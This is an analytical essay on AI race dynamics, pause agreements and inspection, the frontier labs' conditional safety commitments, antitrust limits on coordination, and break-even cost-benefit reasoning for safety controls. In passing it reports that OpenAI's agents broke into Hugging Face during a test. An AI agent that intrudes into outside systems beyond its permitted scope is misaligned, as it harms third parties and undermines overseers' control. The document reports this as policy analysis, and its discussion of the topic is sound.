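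Critics are therefore right that the leading Chinese models have weaker protection against misuse, but this supports a narrower objection than the one about losing the lead. If a freely available Chinese model reaches a dangerous ability four to seven months after an American one, a filter on the American model keeps that ability from most criminals for only about that long. Software companies can still use those months to fix weaknesses, but advocates exaggerate the filter's benefit if they claim it prevents such attacks permanently.

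### Whether the lead makes the world safer

A lead helps safety if the leader uses it to slow down. A government that protects its lead by refusing every delay never gets this benefit. Gan calculated what different policies achieve when the leader restrains itself and the follower keeps racing. The results depend heavily on what happens when the first country reaches AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Gan's main assumption is that the arrival of this AI ends the danger from both countries, for instance because the first country can then defend itself against the other's AI. The last column shows the results without that assumption.

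| Leader's policy | Chance of catastrophe if the first arrival ends the danger | Chance if the second country carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Race at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Raise safety research from 5% to 25% of computing, taken from customers | 57% | 99% |
| Pause for twelve months and do safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Hold capability research at 5% and safety research at 25% | 41% | 86% |
| Slow down whenever the monthly risk reaches a ceiling | 97% | 99% |

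The starting risk is an assumption, so only the comparisons are informative. The second policy does not slow the leader, yet it removes a good deal of risk in the middle column. The risk ceiling makes things worse than an all-out race because it delays the leader late on, when AI is most dangerous, and lets the follower catch up. Critics can fairly cite this result against a badly timed control. The last column is harder for them to answer, because if the rival's AI remains dangerous after the leader has won, winning gives little protection. The leader can still lower the risk there to 67% by slowing down much further and cutting capability research to 0.85% of computing, the least that keeps it ahead, but this leaves it almost no lead. More safety research by the follower also helps. When the follower matches the leader's usual rate of safety progress, a long pause by the leader leaves a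 62% chance of catastrophe instead of 94%.

Some controls also widen the lead. In Gan's model, a follower catches up with a halted leader in 12 months, or in 14.9 if it learns from the leader half as fast. Protecting a model's weights from theft and blocking distillation both slow that learning, so someone worried about China should want more of these controls. In 2025 Amodei made a related argument against the claim that state laws would give China the lead, saying the real risk was selling advanced American chips to China. He was defending Anthropic's own position, but Tom's Hardware now credits the same mechanism for the widening gap.

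Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that racing is itself dangerous. The United States might lose, the race could start a war, and the winner might lose control of what it has built. War is a risk because a country that fears its nuclear deterrent will soon be useless may act hastily in a crisis. They add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. The chief executive of Alibaba has announced a plan to build it, with more than $53 billion of investment, but a company's plan is weak evidence of what its government intends.

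### Would two rival states ever stop?

Three recent models give different answers, mainly because they make different assumptions about the prize and about what restraint achieves.

Roussel and colleagues have two states choose once between racing and pausing. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, which harms both. A state that pauses avoids that danger but is less likely to win. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth less, and losing control costs each state C. Take two equally matched states, a contest in which the winner gets everything, and little uncertainty about who will win. Their formulas then give these results:

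- If C is below about 1.6, both race.
- If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, both pause if each trusts the other to pause. Otherwise both race.
- If C is above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

A government that considers losing control twice as bad as winning is good has a selfish reason to pause if it expects its rival to pause too. If the loser keeps 30% of the prize, the two cutoffs fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. When one state is far ahead, it may pause while the other races to overtake it.

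The result is less reassuring than it looks, because a state that pauses in this model can still go on to win the race safely, while a real moratorium would deny both states the prize while it lasted. It also matters how bad each government believes a catastrophe would be, and the evidence that concern is rising comes largely from expert statements, American opinion polls and Western institutions. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

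Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that each state expects the other to deploy its AI if it waits. If the rival's AI then fails, the state that waited suffers the same catastrophe. The harm is the same whether a state rushes or waits, so it does not affect the decision. Because the state that comes second gets almost nothing, both rush, however bad the catastrophe would be. The disagreement with Roussel and colleagues is over whether a state that holds back makes the catastrophe less likely. If it does, the risk of catastrophe becomes a reason to wait. Tan also finds that sharing enough of the prize with the loser would remove the reason to rush.

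Gan asks how long a pause could last once two states had agreed to it. In arbitrary units, each gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A state that secretly races while the other pauses gets 3.2 and leaves the other with 0.6. Without inspection, both race. Inspectors don't need to be certain of catching a cheat, however. If they have a 32% chance of doing so in time for the other side to restart, a state that cheats can expect

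0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5

which is no better than keeping the agreement.

Such a pause becomes harder to sustain over time because both countries go on installing chips. A follower that starts cheating on the first day needs twelve months to catch up, but one that starts after two years needs only 5.7. Inspectors then have to detect cheating sooner, which costs more, and after 18.9 months the inspections cost more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of inspections extends this limit to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If both countries also commit to equal safety research, the limit becomes 25.5 months. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause, far longer than any of these limits.

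More evenly matched rivals have less time to respond to cheating. With equal computing power and a six-month gap, no agreement can start at Gan's standard inspection cost, though one can at half that cost. A shrinking American lead therefore weakens the case for pausing alone and makes a joint pause harder to maintain.

Gan chose the payoffs for illustration. If a full-speed race carried a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, and that risk determined the payoffs, the agreement would collapse almost immediately because the states would gain too little from it. Governments that disagree about the danger will therefore also disagree about whether the agreement is worthwhile.

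### Talks, and how anyone would check

The United States and China agreed to a dialogue on AI in September 2026, and their leaders discussed the subject again in Shenzhen in November. Britain has proposed an international agreement called the Manchester Compact. These are useful starting points, but none of them is a written limit on AI development that one side could catch the other breaking.

Gan's pause would need each country to declare its computing power, let inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and train large models only where inspectors can see. No such system exists, as critics point out. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are often wrong. Gan also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm, and leaves out what a country might lose by letting in its rival's inspectors. A 32% chance of detection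 makes cheating unprofitable for a government that calculates correctly, but a government that cheats anyway still escapes detection about two times in three.

The United States and the Soviet Union built inspection systems while they were enemies, so the lack of one for AI today does not prove that one is impossible. But without one, no company or government can currently rely on a foreign rival to keep a promised pause.

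Checking a filter is much easier. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and tested the model's safeguards on its own servers, and the British and American institutes published their findings on Kimi K3 a week after its release. If Chinese developers adopted stronger filters, outsiders could find out within days, although they could not tell how many users of an open model had removed the filters. Such tests would not show what a developer does with a model it never releases.

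## Choosing between acting alone, conditionally or together

When a company's measurements show that a control would put it at a competitive disadvantage, it can adopt the control anyway, promise to adopt it if its rivals behave in a certain way, or try to get everyone to agree on it. Anthropic has tried all three since 2023 and has published its reasons for moving between them.

### The promise to pause

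In September 2023 Anthropic issued its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels and set safeguards for each. If a model reached a level before Anthropic had the safeguards ready, the company would pause the training of more powerful models until it did. It would make an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments.

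Anthropic widened the exception in October 2024 with a footnote to version 2.0. The footnote allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's models would then add little to the risk. If it did so, Anthropic would have to acknowledge how dangerous the overall situation was and press the US government to regulate. Version 2.0 kept Anthropic's main promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

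Some changes had nothing to do with competitors. In May 2025, the month it first applied its third level of safeguards, Anthropic dropped the requirement that its security stop theft by sophisticated insiders. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the main danger at that level was many people using an unguarded model, which a flaw in the filters was more likely to cause than a theft. Outsiders can judge that argument on technical grounds, without knowing anything about competitors.

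Anthropic ended the unconditional promise in February 2026, with version 3.0. It now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it no longer commits to meeting the industry standard alone. For example, Anthropic thinks every developer of AI that can automate AI research should be able to argue that even the most capable governments couldn't cause a catastrophe by stealing it. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet that standard itself. It does promise ambitious research projects on security, full records of its internal AI development and several other measures.

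Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in its announcement. Its tests couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial took so long that more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Governments had also moved slowly, and a company acting alone might be unable to build the safeguards that later levels would need. RAND, a research organisation, had judged that stopping theft by the most capable attackers was "currently not possible".

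Anthropic makes the argument about rivals in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It warns that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It also concedes that this "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore withdrew its promise because of a loss it expected but had not suffered, and it reported that the safeguards it had built came "at reasonable costs". The prediction is also open to dispute, because in Gan's model one developer's restraint lowers the risk of catastrophe by a little under a third as much as a common rule would.

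In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI worried that other companies would use Anthropic's policy change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They also noted that Anthropic's new reports would still rely largely on what the company chose to disclose. On balance, though, they thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that nobody would follow in practice.

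That is a fair defence, but a promise made in advance is meant to bind a company when keeping it becomes difficult. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) had written that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed its threshold for automating entry-level AI research. The timing suggests that the old promise was about to matter. Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, so anyone who took the 2023 version as permanently binding was mistaken. Rivals have reason to discount any other promise that a company can make and withdraw on its own.

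Anthropic answered some of the criticism in later versions of its policy. In April it clarified that it could still pause development even when the policy didn't require it. Any company can do this, so the clarification adds little. A more substantial change later that month let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees chosen to have no financial stake in Anthropic, demand an outside review of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers.

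Anthropic also replaced some of its firm commitments with public goals, which it grades itself. It completed one of them, launching a set of ambitious security research projects, by 2 April, though launching a project is much easier than finishing it. A harder goal was to develop an internal method for finding holes in its chemical and biological weapons filters that would do at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists this goal as completed on 6 October, almost three months early, based on a comparison of the company's automated system with the results of bounties it ran between April and September. Anthropic may have finished early because it did good work or because the target, which it set itself, was easy.

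### Going ahead because others already have

Under the current policy, Anthropic can continue even when it believes that AI systems like its own are creating a high risk across the industry. It would justify this by arguing from marginal risk, the risk one company's system adds to the risk other companies' systems already pose.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a criminal could use any of three companies' models to plan an attack, and that a good filter would make a model useless for this. The chance of a serious attack is 2.0% a year if one company leaves out the filter, 2.2% if two do and 2.3% if all three do. The second and third unfiltered models add little risk because the criminal needs only one. When no company has a filter, each can truthfully say that adding one would lower the risk by only 0.1 percentage points, but if all three added one, the risk would fall by 2.3 points.

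The argument is therefore sound for a company that has no influence over the others, but misleading when every company uses it. It also depends on the models being interchangeable. An unfiltered model that is clearly better than its rivals adds more than 0.1 points, because criminals will prefer it.

Anthropic has attached conditions to this argument. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. If it concludes that the industry's overall risk is high, and justifies going ahead partly by its own small share, it must add the following to the report:

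- what it knows about how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors
- how that comparison affected its judgement of the risk
- the benefits, if any, of keeping its models in use or building better ones
- what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation

Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, approve the report and then tell the board and the Trust. When marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve it.

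These are real hurdles, but Anthropic decides whether they apply. If it judges the overall risk to be low, it doesn't have to make the extra disclosures, and if it judges that marginal risk played only a minor role, the board and the Trust don't have to vote. On misalignment (AI pursuing goals its developers didn't intend), Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues mainly about absolute risk, claiming among other things that the expected harm from known misalignment is low.

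Outside reviewers are the main check on such judgements. Anthropic must bring one in when a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers one part of the August report. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

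Critics doubt the reviewers' independence. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic, and Anthropic is paying another evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, $1 billion over five years. At $200 million a year, the contract gives even a large consultancy a reason to please Anthropic. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, and its willingness to disagree with Anthropic in public is stronger evidence about its independence than its distant connection to the company through a donor.

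### Anthropic's commitments about competitors

An appendix to the policy sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations involving risk from the most capable models or the controls on that risk. Two of them use the term "highly capable". A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also counts if AI progress has doubled in speed, to two years of progress in one, or Anthropic expects it to, probably because AI is doing the research. If computing power and better methods together normally multiply a model's effective training by 9 in a year, a doubled pace would multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81.

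If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The obligation ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall safety, and will delay as long as necessary to do so. The obligation does not apply if even one of these competitors cannot make the argument.

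In the last situation, a competitor adopts a single control that is significantly better than Anthropic's. If Anthropic could do the same at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay anything.

| Anthropic's position | Rivals' safety | What Anthropic has promised |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly ahead | Any | Delay until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
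| Rivals close | All strong | Match or exceed them, with delay if needed |
| Rivals close | Weak or unknown in at least one | No delay |
| Any | One rival has a better, affordable control | A significant effort to match it |

The third row is the most likely situation and the most dangerous, and Anthropic has promised the least there. This became a practical matter in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met its threshold for automated research, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier it had concluded, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model had not met the threshold. Zinner notes that both can be true, because the first judgement is about where the research is going and the second is about a single model.

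So the condition about highly capable models is probably met, or soon will be, but the condition about a lead probably isn't. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei says the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. The appendix did not clearly require Anthropic to slow down, but the company postponed its next training run by at least six weeks, and Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay. A company can therefore be more careful than its promises require, so outsiders who want to predict its behaviour should look at its actions as well as its written commitments.

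The same announcement roughly indicates how much restraint Anthropic thinks it can exercise alone. Amodei recommends that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days, though it may lengthen the period. That is about a sixth to a quarter of the recommended wait. Some of the gap may reflect the difficulty of changing the company's practices within a few weeks, but competition is the obvious explanation for the rest.

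### The clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

By contrast, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, lets the company lower its own safeguards after rigorously confirming that a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information that supports that claim.

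Google DeepMind's equivalent is shorter and looser. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework presents the company's safeguards as recommendations for the whole field, on the grounds that they protect society only if all the relevant developers provide similar protection. The company adds that its own adoption may depend on whether others adopt similar safeguards.

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (February 2025) |
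|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Anthropic's lead, or strong safety at every close rival | A rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Other developers don't adopt similar safeguards |
| Effect | Anthropic must delay or catch up | OpenAI may lower its safeguards | Google DeepMind may not adopt its own |
| Evidence | Clear or strong evidence about rivals | Rigorous confirmation | None specified |
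| Checks against abuse | Published reasons, and approval by board and Trust if marginal risk plays a major role | Public notice, no meaningful rise in risk, and staying above the rival | None specified |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's commitments differ mainly in what happens when the evidence about rivals is poor, as it usually will be. OpenAI must keep a safeguard in place until it has confirmed what its rival did. Anthropic must delay only when it has strong evidence about its rivals, so it can continue if the evidence is weak. OpenAI's clause is stricter on this point, but Anthropic asks more of itself when it argues from marginal risk, because people outside management have to approve the decision. Outsiders can check almost nothing in Google DeepMind's clause, since it doesn't specify which organisations count, how similar their safeguards must be, or who decides.

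### How standards can slide, or rise

A promise to stay more protective than a rival sounds like a floor under safety standards, but it is a floor only if companies can measure one another's safeguards accurately. Suppose companies A and B both start with 100 units of protection. Each lets itself relax to a level 5% above what it believes the other has, and each underestimates the other by 10%, because companies keep some safeguards secret. B looks at A, sees 90, and relaxes to 94.5. A looks at B, sees about 85, and relaxes to 89.3. Each move multiplies the level by

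0.90 × 1.05 = 0.945

After ten moves, protection has fallen to 57, yet both companies believe they have kept their promise throughout. With accurate information, neither could have lowered its protection without breaking the promise, because 5% above 100 is 105. A 5% margin offsets underestimates of only up to about 4.8%.

OpenAI's other conditions should interrupt this kind of slide. Each step would need a dangerous release by a rival and a public announcement, and somebody would presumably object after two or three. A single large step is more worrying. If a rival publishes a dangerous model that anyone can run without safeguards, almost any filter is more protective, so OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival hardly restrains it. The only real limit left is OpenAI's own judgement that overall risk wouldn't rise meaningfully, which is the marginal risk argument again.

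Conditional promises can also raise standards. Suppose two companies each promise to match any affordable control the other introduces. If one adds a cheap filter and the other starts reporting its agents' misbehaviour, each will end up with both controls. Anthropic's promise about single controls works this way, but it excludes controls that would cost Anthropic more than they cost its competitor, so it would spread cheap software controls much faster than long delays.

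There is some evidence for the upward version. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its own in 2023, and that some companies later built similar filters against biological weapons. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes one way this happens. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asks recruits who chose the company because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Amodei has much to gain from this account, but the mechanism is plausible because AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers.

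Amodei admits that leading the field speeds it up, though it also makes the leader's example more powerful. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi considers this a bad trade-off because even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate" and other companies respond by racing towards more powerful AI. The disagreement is mostly about how much safety is enough. People should welcome competition to provide good filters and careful monitoring if they think those measures will suffice, but otherwise they have little reason to.

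If two companies each promise to adopt a control once the other has, both can keep their promises without ever adopting it. To avoid this, one company has to go first, or an outsider has to collect the promises and bring them all into force on the same day.

### The pacing statement and the White House Accord

The companies moved towards joint action in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training. At the end of July, OpenAI researchers were among those who signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". One of them, Leo Gao, compared the coming acceleration of AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

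The statement itself is much milder. The signers wrote that the world lacks the tools "to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague. No company promised to do anything. The vagueness probably helped attract signers who disagree about how much to slow down. Asking for tools was reasonable because nobody can yet verify a slowdown.

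Anthropic had described the same obstacle in June, arguing that a pause by one laboratory would mainly change who leads (Quartz, 2026). It said a credible slowdown would need several well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check on the others. This standard is hard to meet, so a company that waits for it before pausing may wait a long time.

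*How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests starting with rules inside the United States. It uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers in a given territory build AI above a specified level of ability, so one government could begin without waiting for others.

In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that each company first admit outside evaluators with the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting evaluators. Altman said that OpenAI would do the same (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*), and Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis also supported the plan. President Trump refused a slowdown, and President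 Xi called the proposal a "Cold War playbook".

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also from September, is consistent with Trump's refusal. It encourages industry-wide steps similar to Amodei's evaluators, but it has no penalties for companies that ignore it and no limits on how fast anyone may develop AI. It therefore gives a company that would lose billions by waiting a month no new reason to wait.

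The Accord could still be useful. Conditional promises fail mainly because companies can't see one another's safeguards, and evaluators working inside several companies could provide evidence of those safeguards without passing on trade secrets. Once a company knows its competitors' safeguards are strong, a promise like Anthropic's to match them starts to apply. A company that secretly breaks a public commitment also runs some legal risk, since the Federal Trade Commission can act against the deception.

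Two groups of critics object to the companies taking the lead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that a commercial race makes the dangers worse but asks why the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when it called for a slower one. The American Conservative article argues that a cartel is forming, since heavy requirements are hardest for new companies to meet and could hurt makers of open models most. In a footnote to its policy, Anthropic asks regulators to spare small companies unnecessary compliance work, which the thresholds in American state laws already largely do. But the objection is stronger against a private agreement on speed, because such an agreement would protect whichever company is ahead when it starts.

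### Antitrust law

Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging". The main American antitrust law is the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts almost automatically condemn some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A private plaintiff who wins can collect three times the damage suffered.

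A safety purpose doesn't automatically make an agreement between competitors legal. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court held that antitrust law doesn't allow the defence that competition itself is harmful. Agreements between competitors can also reduce safety. In 1969 the US government sued the large carmakers for conspiring to hold back equipment that reduced pollution, and the companies settled by agreeing to stop.

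Much cooperation is still lawful. Competitors routinely write technical standards together, and Congress has reduced the legal risk by limiting damages to the actual loss for joint research ventures and standards bodies that notify the government. Companies may also lobby together for a law, even one that would restrict them all. AI developers can therefore share information about weaknesses, agree on how to test for dangerous abilities and hire the same evaluators with fairly little risk, as long as they don't discuss prices or business plans.

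If four developers agreed to hold back every new model for 90 days, customers would go without those models for three months, and a court could well treat the agreement as a limit on output. The companies would reply that they were setting a minimum level of testing, much like other safety standards. Their case would be stronger if each could release a model as soon as it passed a shared test, since the agreement would then be about quality rather than timing.

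On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, according to the Associated Press. They allege that the executives' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. The case looks hard to win on public statements alone, because competitors may independently come to the same opinion and a plaintiff has to present facts that suggest an actual agreement. Subscribers would also have to show that they paid more or got less because of the agreement. The suit can still discourage cooperation, because it is expensive to defend and gives the plaintiffs a chance to demand internal documents.

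The Associated Press also reported that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman thought safety work didn't need to wait for one. The strongest reason for a waiver is that delay is the control that companies are least willing to adopt alone, as Gan's hurdles suggest, and the one that most exposes them to lawsuits if they adopt it together. There is a precedent in the Defense Production Act, under which the government can sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and give them a defence against antitrust claims, as it did in 2020 for the supply of medical goods during the pandemic.

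One objection to an antitrust waiver is that companies could use it for other purposes. Executives who meet to discuss release dates learn about one another's products, and outsiders can't easily tell a delay for safety from a delay that lets everyone save money. A waiver also doesn't require anyone to cooperate. A company could refuse to join and race ahead, and any member could leave when the agreement became inconvenient. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the idea in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

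If Congress set the limit, the companies would be obeying a law instead of making an agreement, and the law would also cover companies that would not join an agreement. Amodei agrees that regulation covering every American frontier developer is the most effective method. But The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that companies should set standards together in the meantime, because laws take time. Guidance from the Justice Department would probably be enough for setting standards. A waiver is worth considering only for an agreement on speed, and should then be temporary and public, with officials present and no discussion of prices, customers or wages.

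### Controls that need no agreement

Many controls don't raise these problems, because one company can adopt them without losing much. The cheapest filters add about 1% to the computing cost of serving customers, which is too little to change who wins a market. A developer that state law already requires to publish a safety plan and report incidents is at no disadvantage to its large American competitors, since they face the same rules.

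Some controls help the company that pays for them. Better protection against theft keeps a competitor from getting a model for free, so a developer has a commercial reason to buy at least some of it. According to Mathur, Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Finding and fixing security holes and monitoring AI agents that work inside the company also protect a developer's systems. Private incentives may still be too weak, because a theft can also harm people outside the company.

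A company can admit outside evaluators without an agreement with other companies, as Anthropic did, and the arrangement becomes more useful as more of them join. The same is true of publishing test methods and reporting failures. These controls take staff time and cause some embarrassment, and they produce the evidence that any later agreement would depend on.

A company can also delay for a short time on its own. Six weeks would cost it about 3% of its value under Gan's main assumptions, and OpenAI and Anthropic both held back models in the autumn of 2026 without waiting for anyone else. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI echoed Anthropic's call for guardrails when the training delay became public, though supporting guardrails is different from delaying training. Longer controls probably do need an agreement or a law: a pause of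 many months, a 60-to-90-day wait before new models may work on their successors, and a large permanent shift of computing power from capability research to safety.

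## Comparing costs with benefits and recording the decision

A company that has worked out what a control would cost, including the customers and time it would lose to rivals, still has to decide whether the control is worth it. That is hard because nobody knows how likely a rare disaster is, or how much a filter reduces the chance. Break-even analysis gets around part of the difficulty by starting from the cost:

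break-even risk reduction = cost of the control ÷ loss if the harm happens

If a control costs $1 million and the accident would cost $100 million, the control is worth having if it lowers the chance of the accident by at least one percentage point. The company doesn't need to know the exact effect, only whether it is at least one point.

American regulators use the method when they can't put a price on a benefit. Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, gives the example of a rule requiring rear-view cameras in new cars. The Department of Transportation expected the rule to cost $546 million to $620 million and to bring $265 million to $396 million in benefits it could price. On most reasonable assumptions, the costs exceeded those benefits by at least $200 million. The department went ahead because the total left out benefits such as sparing parents the anguish of reversing over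 their own children. A critic of the rule can then argue about whether the omitted benefits are worth $200 million.

### A worked example

This example uses invented figures, apart from one that comes from Gan's formula for the race. An AI company is about to release a model that it will sell for a year. Its safety staff propose a filter, which would cost $100 million to run for the year, and a month of extra testing before release. The month would lower the company's chance of winning commercial leadership by about 1.6 percentage points, the loss Gan's formula gives for one of three equal companies. If leadership is worth $100 billion, the company loses $1.6 billion. The harm at stake, say a cyberattack that criminals carry out with the model's help, is $1 trillion, and the company would bear a tenth of it through lawsuits, fines and lost business. For the company, the break-even is

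($0.1 billion + $1.6 billion) ÷ $100 billion = 1.7%

so the filter and the testing together have to lower the chance of the attack by 1.7 percentage points.

Society's sum is different. A rival wins whatever prize the company loses, so society as a whole loses nothing there, and the full $1 trillion counts:

$0.1 billion ÷ $1,000 billion = 0.01%

This calculation leaves out the customers, who would wait a month for a better model. If the wait costs them $2 billion, the total cost is $2.1 billion and society's break-even rises to about 0.2 points. The company's break-even is still eight times society's.

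American agencies were valuing a statistical life at $9 million when Sunstein wrote, so $1 trillion equals about 111,000 deaths. The $9 million comes from what people will pay to avoid small risks. They will pay about $90 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, and 100,000 × $90 is $9 million.

The table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Company's break-even | Society's break-even |
|---|---|---|
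| None | 1.7 points | 0.21 points |
| The month costs only 0.2 points of the prize | 0.3 points | 0.21 points |
| The prize is $600 billion | about 10 points | 0.21 points |
| The company would bear 1% of the harm | 17 points | 0.21 points |
| The company would bear all of the harm | 0.17 points | 0.21 points |
| The harm is $100 billion | 17 points | 2.1 points |

The size of the prize and the importance of speed change only the company's answer. If the company had to pay for all the harm, it would want the control slightly more than society does, because its calculation would still leave out the control's $2 billion cost to customers. For an accident that does $1 billion of damage, the figure in California's definition of a catastrophe, this control is not worth having, however likely the accident is, because it costs more than the damage it would prevent.

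### Why the company and society disagree

In a comment on the government's rules for cost-benefit analysis, Equitable Growth (2023), an American research organisation, explains how to treat transfers such as the prize. Money that moves from one group to another cancels out of the total, but it still affects who gains and who loses. For example, a rule that extends overtime pay raises workers' wages at their employers' expense. The company's $1.6 billion is a real loss to its shareholders, who will resist the control even if society gains from it.

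The prize cancels out completely only if the rival is as careful as the company. Suppose the rival would be one percentage point more likely to cause the $1 trillion harm once it led the market. The month of testing raises the rival's chance of leading by 1.6 percentage points, so the expected extra harm is 1.6% × 1% × $1 trillion, or $160 million. The company can fairly raise this point, but it adds less than a tenth to society's $2.1 billion.

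The company's share of the harm is harder to estimate. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds little evidence that the major AI developers are "judgment-proof", meaning too poor to pay the damages a court might award. This is reassuring for ordinary accidents, but a $1 trillion harm would have exceeded the whole value of Anthropic, which investors put at $965 billion in May 2026. A start-up worth $1 billion can't lose more than that, so even a $10 million control has to lower the risk by a full percentage point to be worth its cost to the company. The paper also warns that an "AI Three Mile Island", named after the American nuclear accident of 1979, could devastate the entire industry, and a company's own calculation also leaves out the damage to its rivals.

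### Weighing the parts separately

Suppose the safety staff in the example also estimate that, without either measure, the chance of the attack during the year is 0.6%. The filter would lower it to 0.25%, and the month of testing would lower it further, to 0.10%. The company's break-even of 1.7 points is larger than the entire risk, so no control at that price could pay for itself for the company.

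The two measures together remove 0.5 points, which is worth $5 billion to society, and cost $2.1 billion. The filter provides 70% of that value for about 5% of the cost. It removes 0.35 points, worth $3.5 billion to society and $350 million to the company, for $100 million. The month of testing removes the other 0.15 points, worth $1.5 billion to society, and costs customers $2 billion. On these figures, the delay isn't worth insisting on, but a company that rejects both measures because of it gives up a filter that would have paid for itself.

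### Where the method works badly

The 0.15 is the weakest number in the example because there is so little evidence on how well AI controls work. AI incident databases are of limited help. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that many of them rely on voluntary reports and may contain mostly the cases that attracted attention. Ten years without an attack would also be weak evidence that the controls had worked, since the chance of that is 94% at a risk of 0.6% a year and 99% at 0.10%.

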